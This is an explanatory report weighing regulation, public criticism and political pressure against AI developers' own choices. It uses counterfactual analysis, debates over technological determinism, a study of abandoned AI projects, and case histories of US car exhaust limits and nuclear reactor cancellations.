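# How far regulation, public criticism and political pressure shape AI, compared with developers' own decisions

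## The question and how to compare causes

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches the public mostly through products that a small number of companies build and release. Laws govern these companies, journalists and campaigners scrutinize them, and politicians can help or hurt them. People debated how much such outside pressure affects a technology before AI existed, and those who follow the AI industry closely give opposite answers.

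One common answer is that developers decide, because engineers and executives choose what to train, what the system will refuse to do, and when to release it. Laws often come years after the products they cover, and press criticism cannot directly change a system's code. Another common answer is that laws and public opinion decide, because a company that defies them can lose customers, staff or access to a market, and managers plan with this in mind.

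Outside pressure and a developer's own decision can both cause the same event. If a chatbot company switches off a feature after a week of bad headlines, the proximate cause, meaning the last decision before the outcome, is an executive's order, but the headlines may have caused that order. Almost every change to a product follows such an order, so the proximate cause is nearly always inside the company, with exceptions such as a customs officer stopping a shipment or a court blocking a website. Identifying the proximate cause therefore does little to show how much outside pressure mattered. It is more useful to ask what the executive would have ordered without the headlines.

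### Influences and outcomes

This report distinguishes three forms of outside influence from developer choice. Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes or enforces, including laws, agency orders, licences and export controls. Public commentary means opinion columns, critical reporting, open letters and campaigns, which have no legal force. Political pressure means demands, threats or favours from politicians and officials that stop short of a general law. A minister's phone call to a chief executive is an example. Developer choice means a decision by a company's own engineers or managers about what to build, train, release, restrict or withhold.

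The categories overlap somewhat. A court's judgment binds the company, so it counts as regulation, but a lawsuit can change a product long before a judge rules, through publicity and the lawyers' estimate of what losing would cost.

"How AI turns out" also needs to be split into four kinds of outcome. The pace of development is how soon a given capability exists. The design of a system is what it does and declines to do. The terms of release are the conditions under which a company releases it, such as testing it first or releasing it later in some countries. Access is who gets to use it. An influence can be strong on one of these and have no effect on another. For example, a law that keeps children off a chatbot may not affect when the next model comes out. Much of the disagreement about who decides comes from people having different outcomes in mind.

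### What would have happened anyway

The claim that a newspaper column or a law changed an outcome is counterfactual. It means that the outcome would have been different without the column or law, if everything else had stayed the same. An invented case shows how this test works and where it goes wrong.

A company runs a companion chatbot that anyone can join. In February, a state senate committee approves a bill that would require age checks from the following January. In March, a newspaper columnist describes how easily a 13-year-old can open an account. In April, the company adds an age check, and the press credits the columnist. To judge whether the press is right, we need to know what the company would have done without the column, and the public facts are consistent with at least three answers.

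Suppose the engineers had begun work on the age check in December and had always meant to launch it in April. Take away the column, or the bill, or both, and the check still appears in April. This was developer choice, and the column was a coincidence. (One could then ask why the engineers began in December. If a scandal at a rival company had frightened them, outside pressure comes back in one step earlier. The test only ever gives an answer about the particular cause one removes.)

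Now suppose the company had no interest in age checks, but its lawyers expected the bill to pass and told management in February to be ready early. The company would then have added the check without the column, but not without the bill. This is anticipatory compliance, a change of conduct to meet or forestall a rule that is not yet in force. Someone who looks only at the laws in force in April will record the check as voluntary. The bill may even fail later, perhaps because the company can tell senators that the industry has already dealt with the problem, but it will still have changed the product.

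A third assumption is that the company would have done nothing if left alone, but the column and the bill were each enough to make it add the age check by April. Removing only one would then have changed nothing, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither made a difference. That is absurd, because there would have been no age check if both had been absent. This problem is called overdetermination, and it arises when two or more causes are each sufficient for the outcome. The remedy is to remove the causes together as well as singly, and to accept that the credit then belongs to the pressure as a whole, with no principled way to divide it.

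| Assumption about the company | Without the column | Without the bill | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had already planned the check | Check in April | Check in April | Check in April |
| It was preparing for the bill | Check in April | No check | No check |
| Either pressure was enough | Check in April | Check in April | No check |

The effect of a cause can also be measured in time. If the managers had expected the bill to die, the column alone might have persuaded them to act. If the bill then passed, the law would have forced an age check in January anyway, so the column's only effect would have been to protect children about nine months sooner. That would still be a change in the terms of release and in access, but a smaller one than "the columnist got children off the chatbot" suggests.

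### Evidence and its weak points

The same public facts fit every row of the table, so telling the rows apart requires other evidence, or at least a closer look at those facts.

The order of events is the easiest kind of evidence to get. A company cannot have reacted to something it had not yet heard of, but it may hear early. Reporters ask for comment before they publish, and lobbyists see drafts of bills before the public does, so a reaction can come before the official date of its cause. Even when the order fits, it could be a coincidence, as with the engineers who started in December.

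Internal documents can directly distinguish between the rows. A project schedule from December or a lawyer's memo from February would nearly settle the matter. Outsiders mostly get such documents through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries, so someone with a case to make has often chosen which ones to show. Staff who expect a court to read their email also write with that in mind. Public statements are even weaker evidence, since a company has an interest in presenting a forced change as voluntary, or in blaming the regulator for a change its users dislike.

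Comparison with companies or countries that were not under pressure comes closer to an experiment. If chatbot makers in a country with no bill and no such column add age checks in the same spring, the pressure probably explains little. But pressure can also change companies that weren't its target, which makes its effect look weaker than it was. Rivals read the same column, and a company that has to rebuild its product for one large market may find it simplest to ship the new version everywhere. The comparison can also make pressure look stronger than it was, because critics go after the largest or most careless companies, which differ from the others in more ways than the criticism they receive.

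Statistical studies extend the comparison to many companies or events and estimate an average effect while allowing for other differences. They need many similar cases, but only a handful of developers make frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and no two of their big decisions are much alike. Researchers also need something to count, so a change in a price or a patent total is easier to study than a change in how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager. An average effect near zero may also hide one case in which a rule mattered a great deal.

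### The view that neither side decides much

Comparing developers' decisions with outside pressure assumes that somebody's decision makes the difference. Technological determinism, as used here, is the view that competition and technical possibility mostly determine what gets built, whatever people decide. On this view, developers and regulators can change only the details.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has done much to turn technological determinism from a term of abuse into an argument people can examine. He separates claims that people tend to confuse. One is that technology shapes society, because the tools people use affect how they live and who holds power. Another is that technology is autonomous, meaning that it develops along its own path largely regardless of what anyone wants. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, which is the one that bears on who decides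 how technology develops.

Dafoe also supplies a mechanism, which is competition between groups. Critics of determinism often say that a technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone to walk through it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that publishes long interviews with researchers, Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody planned it or likes the result.

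Dafoe says that how well determinism works depends on the scale of analysis, a condition that people who quote the argument tend to drop. Over long periods and large populations, competition has time to weed out those who hold back. At the scale of one company in one year, it has hardly begun to act, and accounts that stress social choice may do better. Dafoe treats the two accounts as compatible, since both describe how some technologies survive and others do not. Military and economic competition may help us predict whether capable chatbots will exist in fifty years, but it is almost no help in predicting whether one of them gets an age check in April.

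A much blunter version comes from Mechanize, a start-up that says it aims to automate the entire economy. In 2025 its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, published an essay called *The future of AI is already written*. *Technocalvinism*, a reply by Luke Drago that reproduces much of the essay, quotes its central claim that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. On this account, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. The founders argue that people may build AI that assists workers for a while, but somebody will eventually build AI that replaces them because it will be more useful, so people can choose only whether to hurry.

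The founders' evidence is mostly about convergence. Inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time, as when Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after some 10,000 years apart, both had irrigated farming, street grids and tax bureaucracies. For AI, the founders infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They attribute apparent counterexamples to the availability of substitutes. Societies could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas could also generate electricity, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many states built them.

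The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence than it seems. The two-year gap shows that one developer moved quickly once the means existed, but not how long others would have taken if that developer had done something else.

Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes the convergence evidence with historical counterexamples. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys but moved goods along their wide paved causeways without carts. Drago objects to the usual explanation, that they had no suitable draught animals, because people can push carts. Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nothing of similar complexity appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These cases weaken the claim that inventions appear promptly and in a fixed order once conditions are right. They do less to weaken the claim about the long run, as Drago partly concedes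 when he remarks that Mexico City is full of cars today.

His better objection is that the essay's claim shifts from technology in general to technologies that give a decisive advantage. If a technology counts as not decisive whenever people manage to hold it back, no example could refute the thesis. The founders could avoid this problem by naming the decisive technologies in advance. They more or less do this with full automation, but their prediction has no date, so it would take a very long time to refute.

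Drago also offers examples of steering that worked. Governments and investors funded renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and it now competes on cost with fossil fuels. The United States reached the Moon decades before market demand would have led to it. In AI, Google chose to publish the research paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT although most of its staff, by Drago's account, did not expect it to succeed. The AI examples are developers' own choices and concern the pace of development. The energy and space examples mostly involve public money, which is a different kind of influence from binding rules or published criticism. They show that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, but leave open whether regulators and critics do so.

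Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Mechanize needs engineers, and Drago suspects that talk of inevitability helps it recruit them. His own company builds models that individual users control, the alternative he recommends.

Another reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal more of the determinist case. Written by a self-described technodeterminist, it holds that whether a society's farmers grow rice or wheat, and whether they use ploughs or hoes, matters enormously to that society. This is the first sort of determinism Dafoe distinguishes, in which technology shapes society. But the reply denies that people are therefore helpless. The Mechanize founders compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but never keep from the valley floor. The reply observes that plenty of the world's water is not at the lowest point available to it, and that some ice has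 stayed frozen for over a million years. It also argues that how a society reaches an inevitable outcome matters. Britain was going to lose its empire in any case, but India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands, while Canada and Australia became independent peacefully. The reply accepts that delay can do harm too, since a campaign that holds up self-driving cars leads to deaths those cars would have prevented.

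Even the Mechanize essay leaves more room for outside influence than its title suggests. It accepts that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and denies only that they can forgo it altogether. A delay changes the pace of development, while rules on use affect the terms of release and access, and often design. So a person could accept nearly all of the essay and still think that laws and critics matter for all four kinds of outcome within the lifetimes of people now working in the field.

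### Restraint, failure and cost

Whether societies ever give up a technology they could have had is partly a historical question. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. If even thirty of them proved genuine, such restraint would be fairly common.

These technologies are only candidates. Many may have failed because they worked badly or cost too much, and a ban has no effect if nobody wanted to build what it prohibits. As with the age check, the test is whether somebody would have gone ahead without the law or the protest. This is often impossible to find out for a project that ended decades ago in a company or ministry that never disclosed its reasons.

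Research on current AI projects suggests how much the objection could matter. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and identifies six categories of reasons why organisations decide not to build an AI system, or stop building or using one. The categories are law, ethical concerns, feedback or resistance from people with a stake in the system, technical problems during development, the organisation's own politics and priorities, and lack of money, skill or computing power.

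They then applied the categories to two sets of real cases. One came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025; 91 of these involved a system that its owners had actually abandoned. The other came from an anonymous survey of practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought should have been abandoned but were not. The published survey totals combine all 17, but the case-by-case listing lets readers count the 12 separately. Most cases had more than one reason.

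| Reason contributing to abandonment | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (12 abandoned projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical trouble in development | 23 | 11 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 8 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 6 |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures for four of the database counts, for instance 48 for stakeholder feedback and 38 for law. Organisational dynamics differs most, at three.)

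Critics and the law appear throughout the column of public cases. In the survey column, the law appears only once, for a software-engineering support project whose owner ticked all six categories, while technical trouble appears in every project but one. Much of this contrast comes from how the cases got into the samples. An incident database collects systems that somebody complained about in public, and 85 per cent of its abandoned systems were already in use when their owners dropped them. Many of the surveyed projects ended before release, when no journalist could have found them. Anyone who judges the power of criticism from famous cases is therefore using a sample in which criticism was bound to be present.

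The survey's twelve volunteers were recruited through professional networks and cannot represent an industry. Most of their projects were modest tools, far from frontier models. Neither column passes the counterfactual test. A tick beside "legal concerns", for example, means that the law contributed to ending a project, but not necessarily that the project would have survived without it.

The later history of these systems also bears on the argument about determinism. Chappidi and Singh excluded a number of database cases because the system had come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. Three of the surveyed teams concluded that buying in the work was cheaper or easier than doing it themselves, so their organisations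 may well have ended up with similar tools from other suppliers. These outcomes are consistent with the Mechanize founders' argument for determinism. But HireVue's product did change, and a count of abandoned systems leaves out cases where pressure altered a product without ending it.

Cost is the hardest reason to interpret. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, objected that it produced misinformation. When the university withdrew it, a spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. That may have been the whole reason, or just the part that was easier to admit. The effect of law can also be reported as cost. Chappidi and Singh suggest that the expected cost of lawsuits and regulatory investigations could itself persuade an organisation to drop a system with privacy risks. A manager who does so may honestly report that the project was too expensive,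 even though it would have been affordable without the law.

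## Car exhaust limits in the United States after 1970

In December 1970 the United States Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90 per cent, most of it within five years. No production car could meet the new limits, and the largest manufacturers soon said they could not meet them in time. About a decade later new American cars met limits close to the original ones. The episode is a standard example of regulation changing a technology, and it is unusually well documented because manufacturers, suppliers and officials had to argue their cases in public hearings and in court.

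### Before the Act

Car exhaust carries unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons), carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. In 1951 A. J. Haagen-Smit, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, showed that exhaust was a major cause of the smog over Southern California. By 1957 a joint research group of the carmakers considered the catalytic converter the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US transport department. The group also warned readers not to expect converters on cars soon, and the industry did not fit them to mass-produced cars for another 17 years.

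Carmakers said they could install exhaust controls sooner once the alternative was to use outside suppliers' devices. In 1963 California's legislature required new cars to have exhaust controls within a year of the state certifying that practical ones existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not do this before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could equip the 1966 models with their own devices, none of which was a converter.

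In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest carmakers for conspiring to hold back emission controls. The companies settled, so no court ruled on whether they had conspired. Even without a conspiracy, a carmaker had little reason to cut emissions alone, since the buyer of a cleaner car pays for it while everyone else gets cleaner air. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, made this argument for regulation in 1970.

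Public campaigning helped to get the law passed. Dexter attributes the expectation of much tougher limits to the environmental movement's growing political strength, and the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* also describes the Act as a response to strong public pressure. About 15 months later, General Motors complained that Congress had in effect moved the federal government's existing 1980 goals to 1975. The company was explaining why the deadline was so hard, so it had reason to stress the change. If the company was right, campaigners probably influenced the date and legal force of the limits more than their general aim.

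### How the rule worked

The 1970 Act was technology-forcing, meaning that it set exhaust limits that existing technology could not meet at the time. Earlier federal law had tied the limits to what was already feasible. According to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare, the approach changed because the earlier one had produced poor results.

The limits were set in grams of pollutant per mile, and a car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles. Manufacturers had to meet the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and the limit for nitrogen oxides by 1976. They could not sell a model that failed certification. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, could postpone each deadline by one year, but only if it found that delay was essential to the public interest, that the company had tried in good faith, that the technology was unavailable, and that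 a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise.

The penalty was almost too large to use. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court case on the Act's deadlines, the D.C. Circuit observed that the EPA could in theory shut down an industry on which about one American job in seven depended, but would undoubtedly never do so. The manufacturers could therefore prepare to comply while trying to persuade the government that compliance was impossible, and they held most of the test results.

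### The argument about 1975

Five companies asked for the extra year in the spring of 1972. The EPA had data from about 500 test vehicles, of which only one had met the 1975 limits and none had covered 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the agency, still refused the request. His staff had taken emissions at 4,000 miles, multiplied them by a factor for deterioration, made several other adjustments, and predicted that Ford, Chrysler and General Motors could all comply.

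Ford, Chrysler, General Motors and the truck maker International Harvester went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The judges accepted that the EPA could rely on a prediction but found this one too weak. It was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. For Ford, the EPA used a deterioration factor of about 0.8, which implied that the company's cars would get cleaner with age, whereas the National Academy had used 2.5. General Motors had done little testing of the type of catalyst the EPA preferred, so the agency started with emissions from General Motors cars without converters and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on them.

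The D.C. Circuit also weighed the harm from wrongly granting a delay against the harm from wrongly refusing one. An unnecessary delay would do little harm to the air, because 1974 cars already polluted much less than cars without emission controls. Wrongly refusing a delay could eliminate jobs and penalize the company that had tried hardest to comply. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If the government relaxed the limits at the last moment to rescue a slower rival, Ford would have built costlier, worse-performing cars for nothing. Companies that expect a deadline to be postponed therefore have a reason not to get too far ahead of their rivals. In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA and suggested interim limits.

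Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay in April. His reasons, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), show how far the technology had advanced in 11 months. Three of six General Motors test cars had met the limits after 50,000 miles, and two more had come close. He judged that models making up 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly pass. His main worry was now mass production. He wrote that he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings of stoppages, because they stood to gain from a delay. But two suppliers of converters or their parts gave similar warnings, even though a delay would cost them money.

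He therefore set limits strict enough to require converters on all new cars shipped to California, about a tenth of national sales, and looser limits elsewhere. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had attacked such a plan in a column, citing a supplier's estimate that converters made only for California would cost three or four times as much. According to Time, the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" at even the interim limits. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits instead, but Congress declined.

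In 1975 the next head of the EPA postponed the limits again, fearing that converters would give off dangerous sulphates. The fear proved unfounded. In 1977 Congress delayed the full hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and permanently loosened the nitrogen oxide limit.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
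| Federal limit for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 (nitrogen oxides 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim limits for 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limits after the 1977 amendments | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The full limits thus took effect around the target date of the old federal goals, though nobody can say whether those goals would have been kept. The Act had its clearest effect in the years in between. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record in 1975 estimated that the interim limits had already achieved 83 per cent of the final goal.

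### What the engineers decided

The converters on 1975 cars were canisters in the exhaust system that held ceramic pellets or a ceramic honeycomb, coated with platinum or similar metals. As hot exhaust passes over the metal, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Lead ruins the coating, so the cars needed unleaded petrol, which carmakers could not have made generally available by themselves. The EPA also ordered the oil industry to do this by July 1974.

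General Motors had commercial reasons for putting converters on all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have met the limits without them. Its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American maker's, and a converter let engineers tune the engine for efficiency and clean the exhaust afterwards. The company had also spent heavily on converters, about $215 million by one estimate, and wanted to recover the money. *Business Week* reported in 1973 that General Motors planned to fit some converters even if Congress froze the limits. By then, the company would probably still have fitted some if the limits had been removed, but it is hard to see why it would have spent so much on converters if there had been no limits to meet.

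Honda met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Its CVCC engine ignites a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, and the flame then burns a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder, leaving less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. The EPA certified the result in December 1972, the same month the American companies' lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the technology was unavailable. Nader, in *I Think I Can’t, I Think I Can’t…*, pointed out that Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, had already done what the large carmakers called impossible. This was a fair answer to the claim that no engine could pass, but Ruckelshaus found that the industry could not switch to such engines quickly enough to supply more than a fraction of the ten million cars it expected to sell in 1975.

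Congress decided that emissions had to fall and roughly when, but because it wrote the limits in grams, each company's engineers could choose how to meet them. The government still influenced that choice, since Ruckelshaus set his Californian limits specifically to get converters into production. The nitrogen oxide limit also narrowed the options, because hot, complete combustion destroys the other two pollutants but creates nitrogen oxides. Neither Honda's engine nor a lean-burning one from Chrysler could meet the tightest nitrogen oxide limit without extra devices that might have hurt its performance.

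The three-way converter treats all three pollutants by adding another metal, rhodium, which helps turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen while platinum continues to oxidise the other two. Both reactions work well only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel, so a sensor measures oxygen in the exhaust and a small computer keeps correcting the mixture. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called this "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California's air regulator announced that Volvo test cars with such a system had met even the original federal limits. They emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile and used less fuel than dirtier Volvos sold in other states.

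Critics objected that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles and that the system might not suit larger engines. General Motors and Ford still sold similar systems on some Californian cars of the 1978 model year, and the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) dates the industry's wider introduction of three-way converters to 1981. Volvo had its own motive, which was to defend its American sales with better engineering as Swedish wages and the krona rose. Dexter thinks it quite possible that without foreign manufacturers nobody would have shown the system was practical, and that the government would then have weakened the limits.

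### Evidence from patents

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, tried to measure the limits' effect on invention. They collected 2,098 American patents on car emission control that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. They used official estimates of the required equipment's cost per car as a proxy for how strict the rules were. They tested whether patenting rose with this cost after a delay, using a count regression that controlled for total patenting in car technology. Some versions also controlled for lasting differences between the 15 firms with the most patents.

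They found a clear positive relationship in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two Acts that set the most ambitious new limits. The relationship was stronger in the first period and held for suppliers as well as carmakers. Patenting declined from the mid-1970s, as Congress and the EPA postponed the deadlines, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s.

This pattern is more consistent with an effect of the law than with a general rise in invention across the car industry. However, equipment cost is an imperfect measure of the law's strictness because it also depends on what engineers had already invented. The study has no comparison group of similar firms that were not subject to the rules, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the extra research may have displaced other projects.

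Evidence from power plants offers some support. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the plants' smoke. They concluded that regulation encouraged invention more than public research spending did, and that firms responded to expected rules as well as existing ones.

### Why forcing worked, and its limit

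Technology-forcing did not always work, even on the same companies. In 1970, federal safety officials required automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, for front seats by July 1973. Carmakers fought this rule as fiercely as the exhaust limits, but progress on airbags was much more erratic. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, regard the two cases as close to an ideal natural experiment.

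In a 2002 paper, the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attributed the difference to credibility. They argued that carmakers found the EPA harder to fight because it depended on Congress for delays, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines. They returned to the exhaust limits in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005). Lee and colleagues object that the 2002 explanation neglects how hard each technology was to develop. Both explanations could be right, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

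Exhaust was also an easy thing to regulate. The harm came out of a pipe, and officials could measure it in grams. Any regulator with the right equipment could check a manufacturer's claim, as the EPA did with Honda and California did with Volvo. So few companies made cars that the EPA could gather test data from 13 of them within about two months. It could also hear from suppliers such as Engelhard, which made catalysts and stood to profit from contradicting the carmakers. (Engelhard's officials said that Chrysler stopped buying from them as punishment for doing so. Chrysler said its reasons were economic.)

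Relying on a standard test later allowed Volkswagen to evade the limits. In September 2015 the EPA announced that the company had programmed diesel cars to recognise the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including roughly half a million in the United States.

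Here too the law set the limit and engineers chose how to meet it, but Volkswagen's engineers used software that kept emissions within the limit only during tests. Regulators certified the cars for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions from some of the cars on ordinary roads, in a study for a non-profit group published in 2014. The EPA announced the violation in 2015, and within about a week it told all carmakers that it would add tests designed to catch such software and would not disclose them in advance. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

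## Nuclear power: safety rules, public opposition and the cost of building

American carmakers met their exhaust limits and went on selling cars. In the same decade, American electric utilities faced much stricter safety requirements for nuclear reactors, and they stopped ordering reactors after 1978. Nobody in the country began building another one for about thirty years.

People often cite the end of reactor building as proof that regulation and protest can stop a technology. Others reply that nuclear power cost too much. Both could be right, because safety rules can raise costs. The four main explanations are safety regulation, public opposition, poor management by builders and utilities, and slower growth in electricity demand.

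### Orders before and after the accident

A utility that wanted a nuclear plant ordered the reactor from a manufacturer such as Westinghouse or General Electric. It also needed a federal construction permit and, years later, a federal operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

Utilities began ordering reactors in substantial numbers in 1965, and orders surged from 1970 through 1974, according to the American Physical Society, but utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost* reports that utilities had already postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974. They were short of capital and expected to sell less electricity than they had planned.

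In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and long-term studies found no detectable effect on public health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and began requiring an approved evacuation plan before licensing a plant. It also introduced hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to plants already running or under construction.

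The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, argues in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that the accident sharply raised the cost of unfinished plants and that the United States stopped building as a result. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) also conclude that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet.

The timing is a problem for this view. Utilities had placed their last order the year before the accident, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. The accident may have caused some of the later cancellations, and it may have prevented a revival. But it could be the main reason that no new orders came only if utilities would otherwise have had cause to start ordering again in the 1980s, and there is little sign that they would have.

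### Why utilities cancelled

Demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, but by about 3 per cent a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. A reactor took at least five years to build and often far longer, so utilities had to order reactors based on forecasts of demand a decade ahead, and many of these forecasts were too high.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Hultman, reports the national reserve margin, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent, but the margin jumped to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 per cent through 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity has little need for a new plant, however lenient the safety rules are.

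The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) looked at the reasons utilities gave for cancelling reactors. They often gave more than one. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45 per cent of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered.

| Reason given | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 (the only reason for 5) |
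| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 (never the only reason) |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

No utility blamed regulation alone, even though a company explaining an expensive failure has an interest in blaming the regulator. But the reasons utilities gave overlap. The Energy Information Administration argued that regulation had its effect mainly by making plants slower and more expensive to build, so a utility that said it could not raise the money might have raised it if new rules had not added to the cost.

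The Tennessee Valley Authority's experience helps separate the effect of electricity demand on reactor construction from the effect of financing. The authority was a public body and had no trouble raising capital, yet by 1982 it could not justify finishing at least four of its reactors because it forecast that they would not be needed until too far in the future.

However, slow demand affects every kind of power station, and since 1972 utilities had cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Utilities cut nuclear projects first because reactors took longer to build, needed more capital and had a final cost that was harder to predict. These drawbacks mattered more as interest rates rose to a peak of around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981.

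Utilities also bore only part of the cost of cancelling. They had spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors, but state commissions usually let them recover much of the loss from customers, and they could deduct it from their taxable income. Under the most common arrangement, shareholders bore only about a third of the cost. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described nuclear power as "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

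### How much safety rules added to the cost

Construction costs were rising well before Three Mile Island, though it is harder to say why. The Cato Institute reports that they rose 190 per cent across the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. They used the overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. American reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea, so Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive over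 time.

They describe licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory changes to unfinished plants as a significant contributor to the American cost increase. They infer this from timing and don't estimate how much of the increase regulation caused. Growth in electricity demand also fell while these plants were being built, which led some utilities to slow construction deliberately. Utilities have to pay engineers and supervisors for longer on a slow project, so its overnight cost can rise even when no rule has changed.

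*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) criticised the study on several grounds. Leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay, which is one of the main risks of building a reactor. The French figures came from an official audit that had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding those costs and the interest the French utility reported would raise the total from €73 billion to €106 billion. South Korea was the only country where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and its data came from its own nuclear utility without an independent audit. The reply also objected that nobody could check the data, though the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* now offers them for download.

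These criticisms seriously weaken the global claim. They weaken the American finding less, because Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs through new requirements and longer construction. They dispute how much it mattered compared with other factors.

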